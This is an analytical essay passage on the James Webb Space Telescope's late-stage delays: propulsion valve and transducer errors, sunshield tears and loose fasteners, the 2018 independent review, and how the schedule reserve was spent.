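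The delay may still have protected these tests. Projects short of money are tempted to postpone or cancel expensive preparation like the Pathfinder, and JWST was postponing work every year before the 2011 replan. With the 2014 launch date and the old budget, managers might have sent the flight telescope into Chamber A with fewer rehearsals. But better funding in 2008 would have protected the Pathfinder just as well, without a four-year slip.

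## The propulsion system: a wrong solvent and excess voltage

While the finished telescope waited, Northrop Grumman was still repairing the spacecraft that would power and steer it. Three mistakes in handling the propulsion system delayed that work in 2017 and early 2018. Two involved excess voltage and one involved a cleaning solvent.

### What the valves and transducers do

The propulsion system steered the telescope to L2 and makes the small corrections that keep it in orbit there, according to *JWST Propulsion*, a guide from the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates the telescope. The system also slows the reaction wheels, which turn the telescope by changing speed and gradually build up too much spin. Two pairs of larger thrusters correct the orbit, and eight smaller ones slow the wheels. They all run on hydrazine. In the small thrusters, a heater warms a bed of catalyst,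 and the hydrazine breaks down into hot gas as it flows over the bed.

The thruster valves release fuel only when a thruster has to fire, then shut it off. The tanks hold all the fuel the telescope will ever have, so a leaking valve can shorten the mission.

Pressure transducers turn pressure into an electrical signal, which engineers use along with the temperature to calculate the volume of fuel left. Helium pushes the fuel out of the tanks, and nothing replenishes the helium, so the pressure falls as the tanks empty. If the helium fills a quarter of a tank at launch and half of it years later, its pressure will have halved, provided the temperature is the same.

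### The transducers

In April 2017 a Northrop Grumman technician applied too much voltage to the transducers and damaged them beyond repair, according to GAO's March 2019 report. The independent board chaired by Young reported that someone had misread a step in the procedure and wired a test incorrectly, and that an inspector who should have caught the error took the technician's word that the wiring was right (NASA, 2018).

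Northrop Grumman had to weld new transducers onto the spacecraft, a process GAO calls complicated. In *Written Statement by Wes Bush* (2018), the company's chief executive told the House Science Committee that the repair took many detailed steps because workers had to avoid harming the rest of the spacecraft. Testing and assembly could not continue until they had finished.

Bush dated the accident to June 2016, ten months earlier than GAO did. GAO's date is probably more accurate, since its auditors review the project's monthly status reports. Either way, the transducers were sound until someone connected them incorrectly.

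### The leaking valves

In May 2017, engineers testing the spacecraft found that some thruster valves were leaking more than the specifications allowed. Bush told the committee that eight of the 16 valves failed, and the company decided to remove and refurbish all of them.

Northrop Grumman concluded that the most likely cause was an unsuitable solvent used to clean the valves several years earlier. Dennis Andrucyk, then NASA's deputy associate administrator for science, said the solvent had damaged the seals, SpaceNews reported. He and the review board treated the solvent as the established cause, while GAO and Bush called it only the most likely one.

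Nobody had asked the valves' manufacturer whether the solvent was safe. The written procedure was also unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If NASA can overcome human error and other problems, its James Webb*. Bush admitted the company had lacked a clear enough cleaning process. According to The Space Review's *Too big to fail?* (2018), Young said checking with the vendor would have resolved the problem and called the error "a mistake that should not have happened".

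Northrop Grumman's usual defence of its mistakes was that nobody had built anything like JWST before. Its president, Kathy Warden, told investors in April 2018 that people doing things for the first time have to learn as they go, according to Spaceflight Now's *JWST beset by another problem as Northrop Grumman revamps training*. That defence is reasonable for the sunshield, which had no predecessor, but weak for the valves, because their manufacturer could have told the company how to clean them.

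The delay itself may have contributed to the error. According to the review board, workers used the solvent on valves that had been in storage. The project had repeatedly postponed work on the spacecraft before 2011, so the valves may have been stored for longer than intended. The board does not explain why the company stored them or for how long.

The thruster modules went back to the vendor to be investigated and refurbished. To reattach them, Northrop Grumman used induction brazing, in which a magnetic coil heats the joint until a filler metal melts into it. Bush said this was safer and faster than the previous method. The company expected to finish by February 2018.

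### A new fault during the repair

GAO reported that the company missed that date by a month because a technician applied too much voltage to a component in one of the refurbished modules. Spaceflight Now identifies the component as the heater for a thruster's catalyst bed. Northrop Grumman had to replace the heater.

By GAO's dates, this was the second time in less than a year that a technician at the company had ruined a propulsion part with the wrong voltage. The part belonged to a module that had just come back from repair. If nobody had used the wrong solvent years earlier, the module would have stayed on the spacecraft and would not have needed to be powered up again after refitting.

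Repair can therefore add faults as well as remove them. To replace a seal inside a valve, workers had to detach the thrusters from a nearly complete spacecraft, ship them, take them apart, braze them back on and test them electrically, and they could make a mistake at each step. The project caught the heater mistake, but a flaw such as a slightly weak joint might have gone unnoticed until a later test. One case isn't enough to estimate how often repairs cause damage.

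### How much time the errors cost

Estimates of the lost time vary widely. The table compares GAO's figures with those in slides that NASA (2018) presented in April 2018 and with what Andrucyk said that March.

| Problem | GAO | NASA's slides | Andrucyk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducers | 1.25 months of reserve, shared with sunshield problems | 3 months | 3 months |
| Leaking valves | 2 months | 2 months | About 9 months |
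| Catalyst bed heater | 1 month, probably included in the 2 above | Not listed separately | 1 month |

The figures for the valves differ because they measure different things. Andrucyk's nine months is roughly the planned length of the repair, from the discovery of the leaks in May 2017 to the scheduled finish in February 2018. NASA's slides list 320 days of activity but only a two-month delay to the project, evidently because Northrop Grumman could do other work in the meantime.

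The figures for the transducers are harder to reconcile. GAO counted the schedule reserve the project used, while NASA's slides gave the effect on the launch date. Even so, three months for the transducers alone does not fit easily with 1.25 months for the transducers and sunshield together.

NASA's total of five months is the most useful figure here because it measures the effect on the launch date. Those five months were more than a quarter of the 18 months that NASA then counted between October 2018 and its new launch date of May 2020, but less than 6 percent of the full 90-month delay. The Los Angeles Times reported that Young put the cost of delay at about $1 million a day, so five months would have cost roughly $150 million.

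In December 2017, before Northrop Grumman had finished reattaching the thrusters, Zurbuchen told a House subcommittee that no specific technical problem with the spacecraft had caused the launch to slip to spring 2019. He blamed slow testing at Northrop Grumman, which had used up the schedule margin, SpaceNews reported. GAO partly supports him, since it also attributed most of that slip to slow assembly of the spacecraft. But project officials had said that thruster problems contributed, according to *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns*, a Space.com article on GAO's 2018 report. When NASA announced the next delay in March 2018, Zurbuchen acknowledged "a few mistakes", and Andrucyk said that human error had caused all the propulsion problems.

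### What the repairs bought

Of the three faults, only the leaking valves could have flown undetected. Young cited them as an example of an embedded problem, since the damage was several years old when the test revealed it. But engineers found it through testing they had always planned, so the delay did not lead to the discovery. The two months did give Northrop Grumman time to act on it. A project determined to keep its launch date might have been tempted to fly the valves as they were, and in that sense the time protected the mission. But the work done in that time was rework, because it gave the telescope the valves it should have had all along.

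GAO and Bush do not say how fast the valves leaked, so it is uncertain how much harm the leaks would have done. The telescope had to carry enough fuel for ten and a half years, but it had far more. Three years after launch, STScI expected the remaining fuel to last more than 20 years longer. A slow leak might therefore have used up only spare fuel, while a fast one could have ended the mission early.

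A backup valve on each thruster might not have helped much. Sixteen valves would be two for each of the eight small thrusters, and a common arrangement puts one valve behind the other so that fuel escapes only if both leak. If the valves were arranged this way and the eight faulty ones were distributed at random, every thruster would have kept one good valve in only 256 of 12,870 possible combinations, or about 2 percent. At least one thruster would almost certainly have had two leaking valves. The calculation depends on a guess about the layout, but it illustrates how one bad cleaning procedure can damage both a valve and its backup.

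The voltage errors are simpler to judge because replacing the damaged parts only restored the spacecraft to its earlier condition. The transducers and the heater met their specifications until technicians damaged them during the extra years, and neither GAO nor Bush claims that the new parts were better. The time spent replacing them did not directly improve reliability, and the welding and brazing exposed a nearly finished spacecraft to further risk.

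There was some indirect benefit. In its June 2018 response to the review board, NASA reported that Northrop Grumman had halted operations while independent reviewers checked and rewrote all the propulsion procedures, with advice from the people who carried them out. The company had also introduced a checklist to ensure that quality inspectors reached their own conclusions, which addressed the failure that had let the transducer wiring error through. Most of this came too late for the propulsion system. In July, Bush told Congress that the system had passed its checks and was ready for the next round of tests. The new rules may have prevented mistakes in the remaining work, but there is no way to know how many.

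Bush also reminded the committee that the purpose of testing is to find problems before launch. The valve problem is an example, but the transducers broke when a technician wired them up for a test. Extra tests late in a project require people to connect, power and handle flight hardware more often, so they carry some of the same risk as repairs.

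## The sunshield: torn membranes and loose cover fasteners

The propulsion repairs had shown that handling flight hardware can damage it, and no part of JWST needed more handling than the sunshield. Technicians had to unfold its plastic film, which is the size of a tennis court, to check that it would unfold, and then fold it up again. Between October 2017 and January 2021 they dealt with torn film, a snagged cable and screws that had shaken loose. These faults delayed the launch more than the propulsion faults did, but one of them led to the clearest design improvement of the late delays.

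### Five sheets of film

The sunshield consists of five sheets of Kapton, a plastic film that stays stable from near absolute zero to about 400 °C. The sheet nearest the Sun is 0.05 millimetres thick, about half the thickness of printer paper, and the other four are 0.025 millimetres. All five have an aluminium coating to reflect heat, and the two nearest the Sun also have a silicon coating.

The gaps between the sheets matter as much as the film. In a vacuum, each sheet can warm the next only by radiation. The sheets spread apart towards their edges, which lets most of that radiation escape sideways into space. If two sheets touched, heat would flow through the point of contact. Bely and colleagues put the temperature at about 360 kelvin (87 °C) on the Sun's side and 40 kelvin (−233 °C) on the telescope's. About 200 kilowatts of sunlight falls on the shield, and only about 0.023 watts should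 get through. Bely and colleagues write that the mission would have failed if the sheets had touched or torn, or if the shield had not fully opened.

For launch, technicians folded the film onto two pallets, one at each end of the spacecraft, and fastened covers over it to protect it from heat. In space, the pallets had to swing down, the covers had to roll back and the pins had to release the film. Two telescoping booms then had to pull the film out to either side, and motors had to reel in cables to tighten the sheets and separate them. Bely and colleagues count eight motors, 90 cables and 400 pulleys. Gardner and colleagues count 140 release mechanisms.

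Engineers had no earlier spacecraft to use as a model for the sunshield. Astronauts put up a parasol over the Skylab space station in 1973, but they were there to do it themselves and did not have to hold five sheets apart. According to Smith, the board that Young chaired named the lack of experience with sunshields as one of the main causes of JWST's delays.

Ground tests could fill only part of that gap because the shield, like the whole observatory, was too large to unfold in a vacuum chamber. Engineers built several models to test at room temperature and a one-third scale model that fit in a chamber. A small model can help confirm how heat moves between the sheets, but it cannot be used to check whether a technician has routed a full-size cable where it will catch. To check the cables, the project had to unfold the real shield in a clean room, where gravity pulls on the film and any slack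 cable as it would not in orbit.

The novelty of the design does not excuse everything that went wrong. In October 2015, workers ruined a piece of one of the booms while vacuum-sealing it for shipping, which is an ordinary job even when the part is unusual. The company had to remake it, which used three weeks of schedule reserve, GAO reported.

### The first unfolding

Northrop Grumman folded and unfolded the flight sunshield for the first time in autumn 2017. NASA had just moved the launch to a window between March and June 2019, which gave the project up to four months of schedule reserve. The project soon concluded from this exercise that it would need up to three of those months. By February 2018 it had 1.5 months of reserve left, and GAO warned that the launch would probably slip again.

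The unfolding alone took 30 days longer than planned, according to GAO. But in January 2018 Scott Willoughby, who ran the JWST programme at Northrop Grumman, said that deploying the shield took a couple of weeks and folding it took nearly two months, as *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns* reported. A two-week job cannot overrun by 30 days, so GAO's figure probably includes preparation and inspection.

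Willoughby's figures also mean that most of the time went into folding the sunshield, which the telescope would never do in space. The folding still mattered, because a badly folded sheet might not open. The project had scheduled the job without having done it before, and allowed too little time. By early 2018 Northrop Grumman already had people working on JWST in three shifts around the clock, so it could not make up the time by working longer days.

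These months are hard to fit into the four uses of time. The project had underestimated how long a planned and necessary exercise would take, and it used its reserve to cover the difference. Nobody was waiting or repairing a mistake. A more realistic plan would have set a later launch date from the start, with the same effect on the hardware.

### The tears of October 2017

During these exercises, workers found several tears in the film. Programme officials told GAO that a workmanship error had contributed, and NASA put the resulting delay at two months.

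The tears were probably less dangerous than Bely and colleagues implied in their remark about torn layers. The manufacturer bonded a grid of seams into each sheet to stop a rip from spreading. If sunlight passes through a small hole in one sheet, the next sheet also reflects most of it. Holes that lined up through all five sheets would be serious. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a straight path with an area of one square centimetre would let in about 0.14 watts, six times as much heat as the whole shield is supposed to pass. A long tear would be worse still, because it could change the shape of a sheet and bring it into contact with another.

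This calculation is rough, and nobody could have known how a particular tear would behave once motors had pulled the sheet tight, so the project had good reason to repair them all.

The repairs were rework. Workers handling the film caused at least part of the damage, and the two months went into restoring it. The exercise that exposed the tears may also have caused some of them. If Northrop Grumman had skipped the exercise, the film might have had fewer tears, but nobody would have known whether the shield could open.

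### The snagged cable

The same exercises revealed a fault in the design. One of the shield's six tensioning systems, which pull the sheets into shape, snagged while workers were unfolding the sheets. Each system has clips that release the tension in its cables gradually, and some of the cable is slack during the release. NASA and Northrop Grumman decided that handling the cables more carefully would not be enough, so they changed the clips and added guards to control the slack cable.

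In orbit, a snagged cable could have left a sheet slack and touching its neighbour, or stopped the shield from opening fully. A technician could free the cable by hand in the clean room, but not at L2. Judging by Bely and colleagues' account of what the shield had to do, a snag that controllers could not free remotely would have ended the mission.

Six systems are far too few to estimate a failure rate from one snag, and gravity may have made the slack cable more likely to catch. But if each system had a one-in-six chance of snagging, the chance of all six working would be only about one in three. Even a much smaller risk of snagging would have been unacceptable in a machine with several hundred single-point failures.

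The unfolding test was already planned, so the project would have found the snag on any schedule that included it. The later launch date gave the project time to change the design. In February 2018 the project had 1.5 months of reserve left and did not know whether the change would delay it further. The June 2018 replan then set aside time for the guards. Kimble (2020) reported in a NASA poster that engineers had since successfully made the improvements to the tensioning system.

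The snag also led to checks that nobody had planned before 2018. The *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report* (2019), a follow-up by Young's board, describes an audit of how the sunshield's cables ran and where they might catch. The auditors extended it to every system on the telescope that releases a cable, and engineers made corrections where needed. The project also planned a test rig to study how snags happen, with the first hardware due in May 2019. Engineers could later use the rig to work out what had gone wrong if the real shield stuck in space.

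This work was added verification, and it addressed a fault that could have destroyed the mission. The project started it because the board had asked for it and there was enough time before launch. Under the old June 2019 deadline, Northrop Grumman would probably have repaired the one system that snagged but might not have had time to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

### Screws and washers

In the spring of 2018, Northrop Grumman put the spacecraft and the folded sunshield, still without the telescope, through tests that simulate a launch. One test reproduced the jolt of separating from the rocket, and another exposed the hardware to launch noise. NASA described both tests as routine for all spacecraft.

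Technicians then moved the spacecraft to another chamber to prepare for a vibration test and found loose screws and washers. Robinson, the programme's director, announced the discovery on 3 May at a meeting of the National Academies' Space Studies Board. He said NASA believed all the parts had come from the sunshield's cover, according to *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Suffers New Problem During Testing*.

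IFLScience's *The James Webb Space Telescope Has Been Delayed Again* gives the best available count of the lost parts, about 70 bolts, which it took from The Atlantic. Robinson spoke of screws and washers, so "bolts" may cover several kinds of part. Technicians had to search for the parts because the noise had scattered them. "We're really close to finding every one of the pieces," Zurbuchen said, so a few were still missing. A missing screw is more worrying than one on the floor because it may be inside the folded film or a mechanism. Technicians had to take the covers off for the repair, which at least gave them a chance to look there.

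GAO reports that the fasteners came loose in an acoustic test in April 2018, while Gardner and colleagues write that the loose parts turned up in May after a vibration test. GAO's version is better supported. Robinson said on 3 May that the move between chambers had happened the previous weekend, 28 and 29 April, and that the vibration test was still to come. Smith's slides from that July also place the discovery between the acoustic and vibration tests.

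Gardner and colleagues' version is easy to explain. Sound at that intensity makes a structure vibrate, so an acoustic test is loosely a vibration test, and NASA made the problem public in May. They also place the choice of a 2020 launch date after the discovery, although NASA had announced the May 2020 date in March.

### Why the nuts did not lock

Strips called battens, fastened with screws and nuts, hold the covers down. Engineers changed the design to prevent the fasteners from damaging the film underneath, but the change kept the nuts from locking properly.

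A locking nut grips the thread of its screw so that vibration cannot unwind it, but only if the screw reaches far enough through. An engineer worried about a screw's end poking into the film might choose a shorter screw or tell technicians to tighten the nut less, and either change could leave the nut free to turn. This is a guess at the details, but it fits the checks that followed. One audit looked for fasteners with too little thread inside the locking patch. Another searched 832 drawings for fasteners that might loosen because they departed from Northrop Grumman's standard practice, and flagged 19 of them.

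Engineers would normally test a change like this on the part alone, but project officials told GAO that the cover's design had prevented them from doing so in flight-like conditions. The first realistic test therefore took place after technicians had installed the cover on a nearly complete spacecraft, when a fault in a few dozen small fasteners could stop the whole test campaign.

The project may have given up on an earlier test too easily. During the repair, engineers ran vibration tests on part of the cover assembly and found a separate problem. Those tests may not have been "flight-like", and vibration on a table differs from intense sound. But a crude test of one batten with its screws and nuts might have shown that the nuts could turn. GAO's account of events before April 2018 includes no such test.

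Young (2018) listed "Sunshield cover fasteners improperly installed" for Congress among three examples of human error, whereas GAO blamed the design. Both explanations are right if the design change led to a faulty installation procedure, because Young's definition of human error included mistakes in writing the procedures that technicians follow. In that case, the technicians may have done exactly what the procedure required.

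Better training and inspection would have helped if technicians had been careless. But an inspector who compared the cover with its paperwork would not have caught a mistake in the paperwork. Catching that required someone to question or test the design change itself.

The loose fasteners were also an embedded problem in Young's sense. In its 2018 report, quoted in Aerospace America, the board wrote that two problems had been found "later in the development phase than they should have been". It probably meant the valves and the fasteners, since the wiring mistake that ruined the transducers did its damage immediately. The board concluded that similar faults might remain in the design.

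### Repairing the covers

NASA estimated that the repair would take 5.5 months and built that time into the March 2021 launch date. According to NASA, both panels that reviewed the schedule had concluded before the acoustic test that a 2020 launch was feasible. The launch date slipped by ten months between March and June 2018, so the covers account for more than half of that delay.

The June 2018 replan added $828 million and 29 months to the 2011 plan, or about $29 million a month. At that rate, 5.5 months cost nearly $160 million. The fasteners themselves would have been a trivial part of that sum, which went mostly to paying people during the delay.

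By late July, technicians had installed new fasteners, tightened them to a specified force and glued them with epoxy. They still had to refit the covers and repeat the acoustic test. They had also found unexpected tears and pinholes in the covers when removing them. Vibration tests on part of the assembly showed that a composite structure in the sunshield needed protection during launch, so workers added bumpers made of Kapton tubes.

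The project planned to resume testing on 6 November 2018 and did so on 14 November. The repair used about four and a half weeks of reserve, which was close to the planned four by JWST's standards. Testing had stopped for about six and a half months in all, longer than the official estimate, presumably because engineers had to investigate before starting the repair. Meanwhile, other engineers finished work on the telescope, including the tight frill around its mirror.

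The repair then needed corrections. Auditors found omissions in the tests of the new fastener design, according to the Webb Independent Review Board. Engineers corrected a computer model, estimated the forces on the covers more realistically, and ran more tests to check that the hardware could withstand those forces. A separate check of the redesigned battens and bumpers showed that the parts would move more than expected and could have damaged a radiator that helps cool the instruments, so the project added more bumpers on top.

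Without the audit, the project might have launched the telescope with a repair it had tested against the wrong forces. This time independent engineers looked for such mistakes before the next major test, and the project had enough time to act on what they found.

The loose hardware could easily have ended the mission. A launch would have exposed the covers to the same kind of noise, with the film folded underneath and the mechanisms close by. A screw could have cut the folded film, possibly through several layers at once, or jammed one of the 400 pulleys. If a batten had come off, the cover might not have rolled back, which would have kept the booms from pulling out the film. NASA did not publish an estimate of how likely these failures were, but with dozens of parts loose, the project would have needed a good deal of luck to avoid them all.

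The delay still contributed little to the discovery. Acoustic tests are standard for spacecraft, and Northrop Grumman would have run this one whatever the launch date. If the telescope had had the same bad fasteners on its original schedule, the launch would have slipped while technicians replaced them. The fault was costly because it was found so late.

### The tears of January 2021

The project unfolded the sunshield for the last time on the ground in December 2020, after the final vibration and acoustic tests of the complete observatory. Officials told GAO that only minor anomalies occurred, but in January technicians had to mend several small tears.

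The project had set aside 21 days of reserve for unfolding and refolding the shield. By March it had used 28, and technicians still had not finished stowing the shield. Four of those days went to delays in moving the observatory onto its support equipment, and the other 24 went to the tears, the preventive patches and time lost to the pandemic.

Some of the patches covered areas where the film wears most. Others strengthened one of the five sheets against air that might be trapped in the folds when the rocket's nose cone opened. The patches for trapped air addressed a launch hazard, so they clearly made the shield more likely to survive. The value of the patches against wear is less obvious, because the film rubs when people fold and unfold it, and in space it would unfold only once. Those patches probably protected it mainly from further handling on the ground, and from the possibility that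 a worn spot would give way during the final unfolding.

Repeated unfolding may therefore have reduced reliability in one way while improving it in another. GAO reported in March 2019 that the sunshield had been unfolded twice and would be unfolded twice more. Each unfolding let the crew practise and engineers check that the mechanisms still worked, but it also required people to handle film thinner than paper for weeks. Kapton also degrades slowly in conditions on Earth. The manufacturer had finished the last of the five sheets in November 2016, so they were about five years old at launch. As with the detectors, the delay caused some of the wear that the project then had to repair.

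### Repairs that went beyond the original design

The table compares the five problems by what they cost and what the work changed.

| Problem | Time | What changed | Better than the original design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow first unfolding, 2017 | Up to 3 months of reserve | More time for later exercises | Hardware unchanged |
| Tears, October 2017 | 2 months | Film mended | No |
| Snagged cable, October 2017 | No separate figure | New clips and cable guards | Yes |
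| Loose cover fasteners, 2018 | 5.5 months | New glued fasteners, bumpers | Partly |
| Tears, January 2021 | Part of 24 days | Film mended and patched | Yes, where patched |

The times cannot simply be added together, because GAO sometimes counted the schedule reserve the project used and sometimes the effect on the launch date. The two 2017 figures may also overlap, since workers found the tears during the same exercises that ran late.

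The cover is the hardest case to classify. Glue made the new fasteners more secure than ordinary locking nuts, but the old design should have held its nuts in place without glue, so that part of the repair was rework. The bumpers gave the sunshield new protection, although some may have been needed only because the repair changed how the battens moved. At most, a small part of the 5.5 months went into making the sunshield better than its designers had intended.

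The cable guards are a much better example of useful delay than the covers, and they probably took less time. They removed a weakness that had been in the design from the beginning and could have stopped the shield from opening. The project needed a full-size test to find the weakness and enough time afterwards to change the design.

Technicians could not test the fold that flew, because opening it to check meant they had to fold the sunshield again. The exercises let them confirm that the mechanisms worked and that the crew knew how to stow the membranes, but the crew still had to fold the shield correctly once more after the last exercise. The 2018 replan allowed more time for the remaining exercises because the first had taken so long. That gave the crew a chance to learn a slow job without the deadline they had faced in 2017, before the final fold in 2021.

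## The 2018 review and the last three years of checking

An outside board was already reviewing the project when the sunshield's cover fasteners came loose in April 2018. Zurbuchen had set up the board on 27 March, the day he announced the launch would slip to 2020, and it first met the following week, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Evaluating JWST Independent Review Report*. Young, a retired aerospace executive, and nine colleagues had two months to report.

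NASA asked the review board to consider everything that could affect the mission's success until the end of commissioning, the six months after launch in which controllers unfold, cool and focus the telescope. The members heard formal presentations and interviewed people privately, promising not to quote them by name. They asked Goddard, Northrop Grumman and the Space Telescope Science Institute each to list the ten things that would most improve the odds of success if cost and time were no object. This was a good question because engineers who had worked under a deadline for years could name any checks they hadn't had time for. The project later merged the lists, and NASA paid for the items it chose.

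### Success before schedule

In its report, which NASA published with its reply in June 2018, the board thought that managers can trade cost, time and risk against each other for most of a project's life without endangering the mission. It believed JWST had reached the late stage when they no longer can, and that from then on mission success should take priority over cost and schedule.

The board also observed that no problem in JWST's integration and test was small. So many parts depended on each other that a tiny mistake could delay the project by months and cost tens of millions of dollars. Skipping a check to save a day is therefore a bad decision even for a manager who cares only about the launch date.

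*Statement By Thomas Young At Hearing on James Webb Space Telescope* (Young, 2018) lists five causes of the 29-month delay: human errors, embedded problems, inexperience with novel parts like the sunshield, too much optimism and the telescope's complexity. It does not list a shortage of money, which the 2010 panel had blamed for the earlier delay. The causes overlap, so nobody could use the list to work out how many months each one added. For example, using the wrong solvent was a human error that became an embedded problem.

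The board assumed that people would keep making mistakes and wanted a "safety net" to catch them. This would consist of clear procedures, trained workers who feel free to stop a job, inspectors who look for themselves, and tests backed by independent analysis. The loose fasteners had passed the existing checks even though workers had tightened their lock nuts only until they were flush with the bolt ends.

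Young counted 32 recommendations, while GAO counted 31 in March 2019. GAO probably left out the one about the launch date. When it listed all 32 in January 2020, the last was that NASA should plan to launch in March 2021, which NASA had accepted long before.

Apart from the date, the board's most important advice was to audit the hardware for embedded problems and to appoint a commissioning manager. Mars missions put one senior engineer in charge of the landing from design to touchdown, and the board wanted the same for JWST's first six months in space. It also asked for more test staff, working manageable hours, and for the engineers who had designed each part to stay with it until commissioning ended. Northrop Grumman had moved some of them to other jobs and had to call them back.

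The company had a strong reason to cooperate, because NASA had paid it no award fee for the six months to March 2018, the only time that happened during the contract. It updated 191 procedures and gave its test staff 5,600 hours of training. From July 2018 its inspectors had to sign that they had personally checked the work. The new habits worked at least once. While colleagues were opening a radiator panel by hand, an employee noticed that technicians had swapped a flap protecting it from heat with another flap. The technicians corrected the mistake before going on.

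### The audit for embedded problems

The audit began in the summer of 2018 with two teams. Goddard brought in experts from outside the project and chose what to examine by ranking the risks. Northrop Grumman relied on its engineers' experience to pick likely trouble spots, and the teams then combined their findings. They concentrated on parts that nobody had fully tested, work that depended heavily on a technician's skill, and designs that had changed late. They gave priority to anything that could affect the spacecraft's next round of tests.

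The auditors went through drawings, procedures and inspection records. When something looked wrong, engineers tested it, analyzed it or changed the part. This work included the checks on the sunshield's cables and on the repaired covers.

The paper audit found a fault that an inspector examining the finished part would probably have missed. Inspection records showed that a stud in the devices that hold down the sunshield film had received the wrong heat treatment, and a wrongly treated stud looks much like a good one. The stud passed a strength test and the project kept it. The auditors then checked other paperwork in case Northrop Grumman or its suppliers had misread requirements elsewhere.

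By September 2018 the auditors had finished the first phase and, according to GAO, had found no major design problems and nothing that needed rebuilding. The Webb Independent Review Board returned to judge the work the following February. Its *Assessment Report* (2019) praises the audit's thoroughness and confirms that it uncovered no catastrophic faults.

That result is reassuring only for the parts the auditors examined. They left out the propulsion system, the electronics, and the telescope with its instruments, except where these touched something already under audit. They skipped these parts because other reviewers had already checked them extensively or because they had been through strong test programmes. The board accepted most of this but wanted NASA to put the reasons in writing. It also asked NASA to audit the telescope and instruments, although it thought hidden faults there were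 unlikely. NASA finished the planned audits by September 2019, but GAO does not say whether they included the telescope.

The decision to leave out the electronics soon looked doubtful. In March and April 2019, weeks after the board's report, two electronic units on the spacecraft failed while engineers were preparing for a test. The auditors' reasoning was partly right, because a planned test did catch the faults, but it caught them late, and the repair used more reserve than any other problem after the replan. Whether an audit would have done better is uncertain, because a subcontractor's poor workmanship caused one of the failures, and badly made hardware can have perfect paperwork.

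### Where NASA went its own way

NASA accepted the intent of every recommendation. In February 2019 the board rated 21 of NASA's responses as appropriate, eight as needing more work and three as inadequate.

Two of the inadequate ratings concerned the chain of command. The board had found that people on the project disagreed about who was responsible for it. It wanted Goddard's director to answer for the whole project and report to NASA's head of science. NASA instead reduced the director's role, in November 2018 and again in July 2019, and had the programme report more directly to headquarters, which it said would speed up decisions. The board warned that this would significantly lower the odds of success, because the director controls the people and facilities the project needs. The telescope's later success doesn't show that the board was wrong, because a project can succeed even when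 its odds have been lowered.

The other inadequate rating concerned the rocket. For most missions, NASA's Launch Services Program examines the rocket closely and can refuse to approve a launch. For JWST, which Europe was launching on its own Ariane 5, the program only advised. The board was uneasy about this because an Ariane flight had gone wrong in January 2018. It wanted the program, or an outside body, to take responsibility for the launch. The program declined. NASA got its engineers into more of the European reviews but argued that they could not be responsible for a rocket that someone else was providing and managing. Some board members agreed. NASA had the better argument, because responsibility without control would not have made the rocket any safer.

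By February 2019 the project had also dropped plans to practise the launch-site work in French Guiana with a stand-in for the observatory. The board had recommended this rehearsal, and NASA had agreed to it in June 2018. The board thought dropping it put the schedule at risk but not the mission.

### The replan and the 12 percent

NASA (2018) announced on 27 June that the launch would move to 30 March 2021, 29 months after the date in the 2011 plan. The extra $828 million brought the total to $9.66 billion and pushed development costs past their $8 billion cap, so Congress had to authorise the project again.

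The 293 days (9.6 months) of reserve made up a third of the new delay. Goddard's rule calls for two months of reserve for each year from the start of integration and test until the hardware leaves for the launch site, and a week for each month after that. For JWST this came to about five months. The project, which aimed to launch in November 2020, controlled 173 days of the reserve, and headquarters kept the other 120.

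Even so, the board warned that its date left no time for further mistakes that took months to repair, or for removing an instrument, which could take about a year.

NASA had skipped the joint confidence analysis for this plan because nearly all the remaining cost was wages and most of the remaining work had to happen in sequence, so an estimate of the schedule would also give the cost. That reasoning was sound up to a point, but GAO still wanted the analysis. In October 2019, the analysis put the chance of launching by March 2021 at 12 percent. NASA normally requires 70 percent, which would have meant a launch date of July 2021.

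By then the project had used 224 of its 293 days of reserve. GAO published the balance month by month, so readers can estimate what used up the days.

| Period | Reserve used (days) | Probable main use |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2018 | 40 | Repairing the sunshield's covers |
| December 2018 | 50 | Vibration test of the spacecraft |
| April to July 2019 | 119 | Failed communications hardware |
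| August 2019 | 15 | Unclear |

The reserve fell by 155 days in two months, and Northrop Grumman then recovered 36 by rearranging later work. The net loss of 119 days equals the 17 weeks that GAO later attributed to the two failed communications units. The vibration test was already planned but took longer than the board had expected, and the board thought the extra time was justified. Nearly all the reserve therefore went to repairs and to planned work that overran.

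In June 2019 Northrop Grumman proposed ways to save 65 days, 46 of them by streamlining the vibration tests and opening a large spacecraft panel once instead of repeatedly. Opening the panel less often is sensible because it reduces handling, but shortening tests to protect the schedule is harder to reconcile with putting mission success first. NASA was still reviewing some of the proposals months later.

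Schedule reserve can also improve quality indirectly. A senior NASA specialist told GAO that schedule pressure is a main reason for poor workmanship, because companies under pressure tend to excuse their experts from the quality paperwork. JWST officials said this did not apply to them. Their confidence is hard to share, because an inspector had taken a technician's word for the wiring that ruined the transducers.

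### What turned up from 2019 to 2021

The table lists the faults outside the sunshield membranes that drew on the schedule or led to new work.

| Fault | How it came to light | Response | Better than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal amplifier and data processor, 2019 | Preparation for a planned test | Replaced both | No clear sign of it |
| 501 bolts below specification | Trouble on another Northrop Grumman programme | Strength tests, bolts kept | Hardware unchanged |
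| Loose grounding straps, 2019 | Vibration testing | Repair | No |
| Release actuator, 2019 | Test firing | Thicker restraining wire | Yes |
| Release devices possibly too weak for launch | Doubts about earlier tests | Stronger materials | Yes, if fitted |
| Air trapped in the folded sunshield | Concern about the rocket's nose cone | New vents, patches | Yes |
| Two radio transponders, 2021 | Not stated | Returned to the vendor | Unknown |

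The amplifier boosts the radio signal that carries data to Earth, and the processor handles commands and data on the spacecraft. They failed at about the same time, and both failures involved electrical power, but NASA concluded they were unrelated and assigned a separate review board to each. Engineers traced the processor's fault to particular circuit cards. Fixing the two units took extensive rework. Losing either one in space could have crippled the mission, though GAO does not say whether a backup could have taken over.

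Each of the roughly 180 release actuators had two separate mechanisms that could fire it. In a September 2019 test, an actuator released even though only one of its mechanisms worked. If each mechanism had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one of 180 actuators failing would be about one in six with one mechanism per actuator, and about one in 5,500 with two that fail independently. The test therefore revealed a serious weakness, and the project was right to redesign the device instead of counting the test as a pass.

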